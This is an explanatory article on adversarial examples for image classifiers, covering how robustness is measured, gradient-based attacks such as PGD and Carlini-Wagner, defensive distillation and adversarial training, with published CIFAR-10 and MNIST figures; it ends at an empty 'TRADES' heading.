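# Why classifiers stay less accurate under attack: adversarial training, input preprocessing and the remaining gap

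## What the gap is and how it is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The best classifiers of the past decade are neural networks, which learn from large numbers of labelled pictures and make very few mistakes on the easier standard tests. But they make many mistakes when somebody alters the pictures on purpose, even when the changes are too slight for a person to see. Researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example, and they have known since 2013 that deep networks are vulnerable to them.

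Most defenses use either adversarial training or input preprocessing. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the training pictures while the network is learning and trains it to classify the attacked versions correctly. Input preprocessing alters each picture before it reaches the classifier, for example by compressing it, resizing it, or having a generative model redraw it as something closer to an ordinary photograph. Both approaches have raised accuracy under attack, and adversarial training has raised it from zero to above 70% on the most studied test, but neither has brought it up to the accuracy on unaltered pictures. The apparent size of the remaining gap depends a good deal on what one measures and which attack one uses.

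### Pictures, losses and gradients

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with ten classes (airplane, cat, ship and so on) and 10,000 test pictures. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a computer represents it as a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. A classifier with parameters θ turns such a list x into ten probabilities p(c|x), one for each class c. Its answer, f(x), is the class with the highest probability.

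Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is on a picture whose true class is y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

L(θ, x, y) = −log p(y|x)

The loss is close to 0 when the network gives the true class a probability near 1, about 0.69 when that probability is one half, and about 4.6 when it is one hundredth. During training, the developer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, which is how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

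An attacker can instead hold θ fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, written ∇ₓL. This gradient has 3,072 entries, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one colour value rises. Slightly raising the colour values with positive entries and slightly lowering those with negative entries makes the true class less probable. The attack takes little computation because a single backward pass through the network yields all the entries.

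### The attacker's budget

An attacker who could change a picture without limit could replace the cat with a truck, so any measurement needs a limit on the change. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines adversarial examples as modified test samples that change the model's prediction but are similar to the original, for instance by some measure of distance. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, write this as two conditions on the change δ that the attacker adds to a picture x: the network's top class for x + δ is no longer the correct one, and the size of δ in a stated norm is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

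Two norms cover most of the literature:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … )

The most common budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files generally store a colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each of an image's 3,072 values up or down by as many as eight steps. If he uses the full allowance on every value, the ℓ2 size of the change is (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74. Salvatore and colleagues give 512 as the expected squared distance between two random points in the space of CIFAR-10 pictures, which is a distance of about 22.6. The attacker's largest change is less than 8% of that distance. This is only a rough guide, because photographs are very unlike random points.

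An ℓ2 budget permits different changes. With ε = 0.5, another common setting on CIFAR-10, the attacker could shift a single colour value by half its range and leave the rest unchanged, or move every value by about 2.3 steps out of 255. The first change exceeds the 8/255 limit, while changing every value by 8/255 exceeds the ℓ2 limit. A network trained to withstand one budget is not automatically protected against the other, and a robust accuracy figure means very little without its norm and ε. Image size matters too. ImageNet photographs are larger, and networks often process them as 150,528 values each. The usual ℓ∞ budget there is only 4/255, yet it allows an ℓ2 change of about 6.1.

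Limits on the norm of a change are a substitute for requiring that a person still see the same thing in the picture, a condition nobody knows how to define exactly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues chose the set of allowed changes with that aim in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), and left richer notions of similarity to future research. Most work since then has continued to use the norms.

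### Clean and robust accuracy

For n test pictures xᵢ with true classes yᵢ, let 1[…] equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then:

clean accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

Because of the minimum in its definition, robust accuracy counts a picture only if the network classifies every version of it within the budget correctly. Since δ = 0 is among the allowed changes, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The robustness gap is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy for the same network.

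A small gap does not necessarily mean that a classifier is good. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is right on a tenth of CIFAR-10 with or without an attack, so its gap is zero. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attack, the networks ended up predicting one fixed class for every input, although the same networks had been accurate after ordinary training. The gap should therefore be reported together with the accuracies with and without an attack.

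### Projected gradient descent

To evaluate the minimum one has to search for the worst δ. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats one update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the picture after t steps and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every colour value moves by α. The projection Π then maps the result to the nearest picture within the budget around the original x. In the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping each value to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1.

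For example, a colour value might start at 100 on the scale of 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. While its gradient entry stays positive, the value rises through 102, 104 and 106 to 108. The next step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. The other 3,071 values are also changing, which can flip the sign of this entry and send the value back down. The attack can therefore correct earlier steps, an advantage over the older one-step fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full ε. With an ℓ2 budget, the attacker usually steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks δ whenever it grows longer than ε.

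PGD raises the loss as a proxy for the attacker's goal, which is to change the model's top predicted class. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and may try again from others.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An attack can show that a classifier is not robust on a picture by finding a misclassified version within the budget, but a failed attack doesn't show that no such version exists. Evaluators can't test every version. Even if the attacker keeps to whole steps on the 0 to 255 scale, each colour value has up to 17 settings within a budget of 8, which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of a single CIFAR-10 picture. In practice, evaluators count a picture as robust if their attacks fail on it. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the resulting figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may exist.

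A network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks shows how loose such a bound can be. It classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but only 56.1% under the one-step attack at 8/255. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and to 45.8% under twenty. Testing it with only the one-step attack would have overstated its robustness by at least ten percentage points.

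The error can be much larger. The same paper mentions earlier work that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 per value, based only on the one-step attack. That figure reflected the weakness of the attack, because an attacker who may move every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. A classifier must give all these grey pictures the same answer, so it can be right on only one class.

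Combining attacks tightens the bound on robust accuracy if the results are combined picture by picture. If one attack defeats the network on half of the test pictures and another defeats it on the other half, measured robust accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but true robust accuracy is zero. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore recommends running many attacks and scoring each picture by the attack that worked best on it.

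Convex relaxation can also give a lower bound on robust accuracy. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* lists three ways to search for the worst-case loss: gradient search, which gives a lower bound on it, exact combinatorial optimisation, which gives its value, and convex relaxation, which gives a provable upper bound. If convex relaxation proves that the loss on a picture stays below 0.69 everywhere within the budget, the true class always keeps more than half of the probability, so no attack within that budget can succeed on that picture. The share of pictures with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, though for large networks it tends to be well below the accuracy measured with attacks.

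How much the attacker knows also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and at most sends it inputs and reads its outputs. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of that defence. NIST classes this as a white-box attack.

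Black-box scores can make a network look much more robust than it is. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on a separately trained copy of their network and tested the original on the resulting pictures, the original scored 64.2%. When the copy was trained only on ordinary pictures, the original scored 86.0%, barely below its clean accuracy. These scores are useful because a real attacker may well have only black-box access, but they are poor estimates of accuracy under the worst-case attack.

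Adaptive attacks take more work because they have no fixed recipe. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examines thirteen defences. Its procedure is to read the paper for reasons why the defence might fail, construct a loss function on which gradient descent could succeed, choose a method of minimising it, and repeat the process using what the last attempt revealed. Skipping this work has led to mistaken claims of robustness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that few defences had withstood adaptive attacks and that most papers proposing a defence were soon shown to be wrong.

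### Two quantities under one name

"The accuracy lost to robustness" can mean either of two things. The robustness gap is the difference between clean and robust accuracy in a single network. The clean-accuracy drop is how much less accurate a defended network is on ordinary images than a comparable undefended network.

Two CIFAR-10 networks show the difference. Their robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with a budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, also uses AutoAttack for its scores. The first network is an undefended WideResNet-28-10, a common design whose two numbers give its depth and width. Salvatore and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. The gap is 94.78 points because the attack produced a misclassified version of every picture that the network had classified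 correctly.

The second is a much larger defended network, the WideResNet-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so the gap is 20.0 points. It misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 test images without any attack, and the attack adds another 1,997, for a total of 2,629.

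The defence lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 1.1 points compared with the undefended network of Salvatore and colleagues. That network is a WideResNet-28-10, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of defended and undefended networks, lists a published accuracy of 96.0% for the same design, which makes the loss 2.3 points. Compared with the best undefended CIFAR-10 model of any design, at 99.50%, the loss is 5.8 points. The ideal reference would be an undefended WideResNet-94-16, but Bunzel found no published figure for one. The gap is 20.0 points whichever reference is used, because it is measured on the defended network alone.

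Bunzel calculated the loss of accuracy for the 186 defended models on RobustBench. The table gives the averages in percentage points, and its gap is the difference between the two mean accuracies. CIFAR-100 has images the same size as those in CIFAR-10, divided into a hundred classes.

| Test and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Robustness gap | Cost against the best undefended model | Cost against a similar design |
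|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 34.05 | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 15.43 | 7.71 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 34.49 | 29.47 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 26.43 | 17.88 | 8.52 |

The last column is the closest estimate of the defence's own effect, but it is approximate. For 94 of the models, Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a related design, and the reference figures come from published papers and model collections, where training and testing methods varied.

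Even so, the gap and the loss of clean accuracy do not rise and fall together, either across datasets or over time. At the same ℓ∞ budget, defended models have almost equal gaps on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but their loss of clean accuracy relative to a similar design is more than twice as large on CIFAR-100. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues had a gap of at least 41.5 points, and its clean accuracy was 7.9 points below the 95.2% that the same architecture reached with ordinary training. The 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues had a gap less than half as large. Its loss of clean accuracy was also smaller, but ranged from a seventh to about three quarters of the 2017 figure, depending on which of the three references above is used.

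## 2013–2017: the first explanations and the first defences

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were the first to report adversarial examples in deep image classifiers. For a picture x and a wrong class l, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

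This is hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they minimised c·‖r‖ + L(θ, x + r, l) instead and searched over the constant c. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the network becomes more confident in the wrong class. They optimised with L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that uses gradients and a running estimate of curvature.

Szegedy et al. (2013) found a close adversarial example for every picture they tried, on every network. Against AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average change over 64 pictures was 0.0065 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps out of 255. One of their small networks classified MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 grey pixels, and made no mistakes on its training pictures. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made it wrong on all of them, while random noise about five times as large made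 it wrong on 5%.

The examples also fooled other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training pictures into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Changes just large enough to fool the first network made the second wrong on only 5.9% of test pictures, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, the second network's error rose to 43%, while noise of that size caused only 2.7%. The error was 98% for a network with a different design trained on the same half as the first. The quirks of one training run or one sample of pictures therefore can't fully explain why the examples work.

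Their own tentative explanation was that adversarial examples lie in pockets of extremely low probability, which a test set almost never contains but which are spread through the space of pictures as the rational numbers are spread among the reals. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, developed the analogy with a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers but gives the wrong answer on every rational number. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so the classifier passes any random test, yet every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. The analogy shows that a classifier can be highly accurate and still be vulnerable near every input, but it doesn't explain why a network would learn such a strange rule, or why two networks with no training pictures in common would have pockets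 in the same places. Later work also found that adversarial examples form dense regions instead of isolated points, and *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) treats this as evidence against the idea.

### The linearity argument

Szegedy and colleagues had put the pockets down to the high non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks were too linear. Their argument starts from a model that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. If an attacker adds η to the picture, the score becomes

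w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

If each input value can change by at most ε, the attacker raises the score most by moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so η = ε · sign(w). Each input then adds ε|wᵢ|, and the score rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The increase therefore grows with n even though the limit on each value stays the same.

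For a CIFAR-10 picture, n is 3,072. With m = 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the score moves by 3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255, or about 9.6. If every value instead moves by 8/255 in a random direction, the contributions mostly cancel. When all the weights have the same size, the typical movement is then (8/255) × 0.1 × √3,072, or about 0.17. The aligned change moves the score 55 times as far, although each value changes by the same amount. If the score is the log-odds of the true class against one other class, an aligned change lowers a probability of 99% to 0.7%, while a random change of typical size lowers it to 98.8%.

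A deep network is not a linear model, but over a short enough distance its loss is approximately linear in the picture:

L(θ, x + η, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + η · ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)

The gradient now plays the part of the weights. Each product of ηᵢ and its gradient entry is largest when ηᵢ has the entry's sign and the full size ε, which gives the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This is exactly the worst change within the ℓ∞ budget for two-class logistic regression, but for a deep network, how close it comes to the worst change depends on how accurate the linear approximation is.

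Using the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error of a maxout network, a type of network built from linear pieces, to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% on the mistakes. A convolutional maxout network on CIFAR-10 reached 87.15% error at ε = 0.1, but the images had been rescaled, so this budget is not comparable with 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of an attack that needed so little computation as evidence that adversarial examples result from linearity.

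The argument could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the direction of the change is what matters, an example made for one network will fool any other whose gradient points roughly the same way, and networks that learn the same task may well end up with similar weights. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues compared the maxout network with a simple linear classifier. When both misclassified an example, the linear classifier gave the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. By the same measure, a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near a stored centre and is much less linear, agreed with the maxout network 54.3% of the time. They did not claim that this explanation accounts for every mistake that transfers.

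### What linearity leaves unexplained

Tanay and Griffin objected that the score itself also grows with the number of inputs. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the picture gets larger, w·x and w·η grow together and their ratio stays constant. To check, they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of inputs by 51, and trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s. The ℓ2 change that fooled the classifier on 99% of digits rose from 4.6 to 31, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the larger pictures were no easier to attack. They enlarged the digits by interpolation, though, so most of the new pixels repeat what their neighbours show, and the test is weaker evidence about problems where additional inputs carry new information.

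They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The images are 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on them learned weights near 0 for the left half and near 1 for the right. Its score is therefore about 0 for a black half and 5,000 for a white one, with the boundary at 2,500. An aligned change of 8/255 per pixel moves the score by 157, or 6% of the way to the boundary. To change the answer, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which a person would also see. An attack succeeds only if it moves the score past the boundary, and the linearity argument doesn't predict how far away the boundary is.

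Tanay and Griffin's alternative, boundary tilting, concerns this distance. Real pictures vary a great deal in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. A boundary can tilt along a direction in which the data barely vary and still separate the classes, because almost no pictures lie where the tilt would change their classification, but it then runs close to all of them. In one of their calculations, the data have variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Increasing the boundary's tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of pictures, but for a point one unit from the centre along the high-variance direction, it reduces the distance to the boundary from 0.99 to 0.16.

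On the 3s and 7s, Tanay and Griffin controlled the tilt with regularisation, a penalty that discourages a classifier from fitting its training pictures too closely. They measured the angle between each classifier and the simplest one, which assigns a digit to the class with the nearer average picture. The angle was about 4 degrees under the strongest penalty and 83 degrees under one of the weakest. With little regularisation, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the adversarial changes began to look like the faint noise that fools deep networks. Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial examples in deep networks also result from overfitting, but said they did not know how to regularise such networks effectively.

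One of their own experiments casts doubt on that diagnosis. When they rescaled the pixels before training, the error on test digits fell to 1.2%, from 2.7% in their earlier experiment, while the tilt rose to about 86 degrees. The more accurate classifier was much easier to attack, so good performance on new pictures doesn't show that the boundary is upright. Overfitting also doesn't easily explain why attacks transfer between networks that share no training pictures. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) kept the idea of tilt without the overfitting explanation, conjecturing that adversarial training works by removing tilt along directions in which the data vary little.

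The evidence is mixed on whether deep networks are linear over the relevant distances. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) found that the target class's score changed almost linearly along the straight line from a picture to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where networks bend along a line and found more bends in the fast gradient sign direction than in a random one. Both results can be right, since a function with many small bends may still be close to linear overall.

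A single step was also less reliable than linearity would suggest. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), one group found that it caused 63% to 69% error on ImageNet at every limit on pixel change from 2 to 32 levels out of 255, so raising the limit sixteenfold hardly helped. Carlini and Wagner tried to make ImageNet pictures be classified as randomly chosen wrong classes. A single step succeeded on 2% of pictures, even though they searched for the best ε for each one, while many small steps succeeded on 99%, so the gradient evidently changes a good deal as the picture changes.

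Linearity therefore explains why a small coordinated change can fool a classifier when a small random one cannot, but it doesn't predict which classifiers are vulnerable or how vulnerable they are. In 2026 Salvatore and colleagues still listed linearity and tilted boundaries among the proposed explanations and described the origins of adversarial examples as mysterious.

### Training on single steps

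Szegedy and colleagues had already tried mixing adversarial examples into the training set. On MNIST this brought the ordinary test error of a small network below 1.2%, from 1.6% with weight decay alone, but L-BFGS was too slow for the method to be practical. The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient per picture, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to train on a combined loss:

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

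Adversarial training cut the maxout network's error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error between 86% and 91%, as expected, because random signs tend to cancel out. With adversarial training, the error on unaltered digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network reached an average of 0.78%.

However, the 17.9% was measured against the same attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues later found that single-step training could leave a network with no robustness to PGD. This can happen because the combined loss penalises mistakes at only two points for each picture: the original and the corner of the ℓ∞ box that the gradient at x indicates. The network can reduce this loss by classifying the whole box correctly, or by bending its loss near x so that the gradient points to a harmless corner. Nothing in the training loss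 favours the first solution over the second.

Suppose that, as one colour value rises, the loss climbs from 0.1 at the original to 3.0 four levels up, then falls back to 0.1 at eight. With a budget of 8, the single-step attack moves directly to eight levels up, where the network is confident and correct. PGD with a step of 2 recomputes the gradient along the way and stops near the peak, where the true class has a probability of only 5%. Single-step training doesn't include images near that peak, so nothing pushes the loss down there. It would be enough if the loss were linear within the budget, but the training itself can make the loss less linear.

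### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence that needed no adversarial examples. It changes the softmax, the last operation in a classifier, which turns raw class scores Z₁, Z₂, … (the logits) into probabilities. With a temperature T, the probability of class i is

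pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ/T)

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The developer trains a first network at a high temperature, say 100, and records its probabilities for every training picture. A second network of the same design then learns to reproduce those probabilities, also at temperature 100. The developer sets the temperature back to 1 when the second network is in use. Training on the more even probabilities was meant to produce a smoother classifier.

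Papernot and colleagues reported that defensive distillation cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to less than 0.5% and shrank the gradients an attacker relies on by a factor of 10³⁰. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

The tiny gradients made the test unreliable. A network that trains with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner measured the total size of the logits and found an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. If the true class's logit is 5 higher than another class's in an ordinary network, the other class's probability is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, of the true class's. A gap 100 times larger makes the ratio e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient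 of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the correct one (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest). When the network is correct and its probabilities round to exactly 1 and 0, the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

Multiplying all the logits by 100 does not move the decision boundary, because the largest logit stays the largest. Every picture keeps its class, and every adversarial example still fools the network. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner modified an existing attack by shrinking the inputs to the softmax again and making two other minor changes. The modified attack made the distilled network assign a class of their choice to 96.4% of MNIST pictures, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average.

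Their longer paper replaced the attack altogether. For a target class t, it looks for the δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

g(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The function g compares the target's logit with the highest of the others. With κ = 0, it is positive until the target's logit is the highest and then stays at zero, so the optimiser can then focus on making δ smaller. A larger κ requires a more confident mistake. Because g uses the logits directly, the softmax can't flatten its gradient. Carlini and Wagner chose c by binary search. To keep pixel values in range, they wrote each as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any v, and optimised over v.

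This attack and its versions for the ℓ∞ norm and for the number of altered pixels succeeded on 100% of pictures on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, even when the target was the hardest class. Carlini and Wagner counted a success however large the change was, so the sizes of the changes matter too. For random target classes, the average ℓ2 change on MNIST was 2.2 for the distilled network and 1.76 for the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.60 for the distilled network and 0.33 for the ordinary one. Distillation made the attacker's changes somewhat larger but did not cut the success rate to half a percent.

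The earlier attacks failed for different reasons. Papernot and colleagues had tested with an attack that picks pixels by the gradient of the probabilities, and that gradient had vanished. A version that uses logits also failed, because it gave changes in the scores of very unlikely classes as much weight as changes in the scores of the most likely ones. Dividing the logits by T made the L-BFGS attack work, but not the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

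### Weak attacks as tests

Distillation had looked secure because attacks that relied on the distilled network's gradients failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. Researchers came to call this gradient masking, and later work classified its forms as obfuscated gradients. Carlini and Wagner asked designers to test new defences against, at minimum, strong attacks such as theirs. They also proposed a check that does not need the defended network's gradients. The tester raises κ to make high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network, then checks whether they transfer to the defended one, as they did to distilled networks.

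Carlini and Wagner's attack also got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). Papernot and McDaniel revised distillation to avoid gradient masking and, according to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), still considered it an advantage that the defender need not generate adversarial examples. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues instead used a multi-step attack to generate adversarial examples during training.

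## 2017–2019: adversarial training as a worst-case problem

Mądry and colleagues first defined what training should achieve and then looked for an attack to train with. They wanted parameters θ that solve

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over pictures x and their true classes y. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change that most raises the loss of a given network. In the outer minimum, the developer looks for a network whose loss stays low even after that change. Problems of this form belong to robust optimisation, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

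Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the pictures and does not limit the loss on nearby ones. If ρ is close to zero, nearly every picture has a low loss under any change within the budget, so attacks within the budget will almost always fail, whatever method they use. The single-step training of Goodfellow and colleagues fits the same formula, with a linear approximation in place of the inner maximum, while Mądry and colleagues used PGD. No known method is guaranteed to find either optimum for a deep network, so researchers had to test by experiment whether this would work.

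### One training step

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 levels out of 255 and seven PGD steps of 2 levels each. One round of training goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and shift every colour value by a random amount within the budget.
2. Hold θ fixed and run the seven PGD steps on each picture, starting from its shifted version.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures, using their original classes. Take its gradient with respect to θ and move θ a small step in the opposite direction.

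The network changes slightly after each batch, so the attack starts again for the next one. Seven steps of 2 levels can move a colour value by up to 14 levels, nearly the whole 16-level range. The developer needs only one random start per picture, because each picture gets a new one the next time it comes up.

### When the gradient is valid

Step 3 treats the attacker's change as a constant. But the worst change depends on θ, so it is not obvious that this gradient leads towards a lower ρ. Mądry and colleagues justified it with Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. For a single picture, write g(θ, δ) for L(θ, x + δ, y) and φ(θ) for its maximum over the allowed δ. Suppose that the allowed set is closed and bounded, that the gradient of g with respect to θ is continuous, and that there is exactly one worst change δ*. Then

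∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

A small step in θ slightly shifts the worst change, δ*. Because δ* already maximizes the loss, this shift doesn't change the loss to first order, and the developer can ignore it.

The uniqueness condition matters because, if several changes tie for the worst, a step against the gradient at one of them can raise φ. The slope of φ in a direction h is then the largest value of h · ∇_θ g(θ, δ) among the tied changes. Mądry and colleagues concluded that a step against the gradient at any one of them lowers φ, but they proved only that a step along that gradient raises it. Suppose a network has one parameter, and two changes give losses of 1 + θ and 1 − 2θ. At θ = 0 both losses are 1. If PGD finds the first change, the developer lowers θ, say to −0.1. The first loss falls to 0.9, but the second, which is now the maximum, rises to 1.2.

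Exact ties are unlikely in practice, but near-ties can have the same effect when steps are not tiny, and they may be common. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, although the end points were about as far apart as random points in the budget. The loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily during training, so the problem did not stop the method from working.

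Two other conditions fail. Networks usually contain units whose gradient jumps at a kink, though training almost never lands exactly on one. More importantly, PGD may stop at a local maximum that is not the worst change. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that the theorem still holds if the allowed set is restricted to a region where the point PGD found is the worst. The update then lowers the loss at that point but is not guaranteed to lower it elsewhere in the budget. The developer is therefore minimising a lower bound on ρ, which can be far below ρ itself.

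Mądry and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples made with a one-step attack. It classified 95.1% of test pictures correctly under that attack but none under PGD, a multi-step attack. It scored 90.3% on unaltered pictures, lower than under the one-step attack.

The clustering of losses is the main evidence that PGD is a strong attack. It led Mądry and colleagues to conjecture that no attack using only gradients would find input changes that raise the loss much more than PGD's. They acknowledged that isolated points with far higher loss might exist, but these would be hard to find with gradient methods.

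### Digits and photographs

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. After ordinary training, their network classified 99.2% of unaltered digits correctly and 6.4% under the one-step attack. After training with 40 PGD steps, it scored 98.8% on unaltered digits and 93.2% under one run of the 40-step PGD attack. When the attack used 100 steps and 20 random starts, accuracy fell to 89.3%, 9.5 points below the score on unaltered digits.

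The CIFAR-10 network did much worse, with a gap of 41.5 points. It still scored 45.8% under PGD, far above the 3.5% that the same design scored after ordinary training.

Part of the difference is that a network can remove most of an attack on MNIST by applying a threshold to each pixel. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, and a change of 0.3 can't move such a pixel from one side of 0.5 to the other. Mądry and colleagues found these thresholds in the first layer of their robust MNIST network, which used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Colour photographs have many intermediate values, so thresholding would destroy much of the picture. Even on MNIST, thresholds alone were not enough. When Mądry and colleagues built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test picture.

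### Larger networks

Mądry and colleagues expected robust classification to need larger networks. In their illustration, a straight line separates two groups of points but cuts through the boxes around them, and only a more complicated boundary keeps every box on the right side. On MNIST they started with a network of 2 and 4 filters in its two convolutional layers and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks predicted a single class for every input, while larger ones reached a lower loss under attack.

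For CIFAR-10, they compared a residual network with a version with layers ten times as wide. The last row of the table comes from a later version of Mądry and colleagues' paper.

| | Narrow network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 92.7% | 95.2% |
| Clean accuracy, PGD training | 79.4% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy under 20 PGD steps, PGD training | 43.7% | 45.8% |
| Robustness gap, PGD training | 35.7 points | 41.5 points |
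| Loss on attacked training pictures, PGD training | 1.11 | 0.0218 |

The extra width mainly improved accuracy on unaltered images. It cut the loss of clean accuracy from 13.3 points to 7.9 but raised robust accuracy by only 2.1 points, so the gap between clean and robust accuracy grew.

A loss of 1.11 corresponds to a probability of about 33% for the true class, and a loss of 0.0218 to about 98%. The wide network had therefore nearly solved the min-max problem on its training pictures, at least as measured by the attack used in training. Yet under attack it misclassified more than half of the test pictures. Much of the robustness it had learned around its training pictures did not carry over to new ones, so a lack of capacity or a failure to minimise the training loss cannot explain most of that error. Later research tackled this problem with more data and with remedies for overfitting.

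### TRADES

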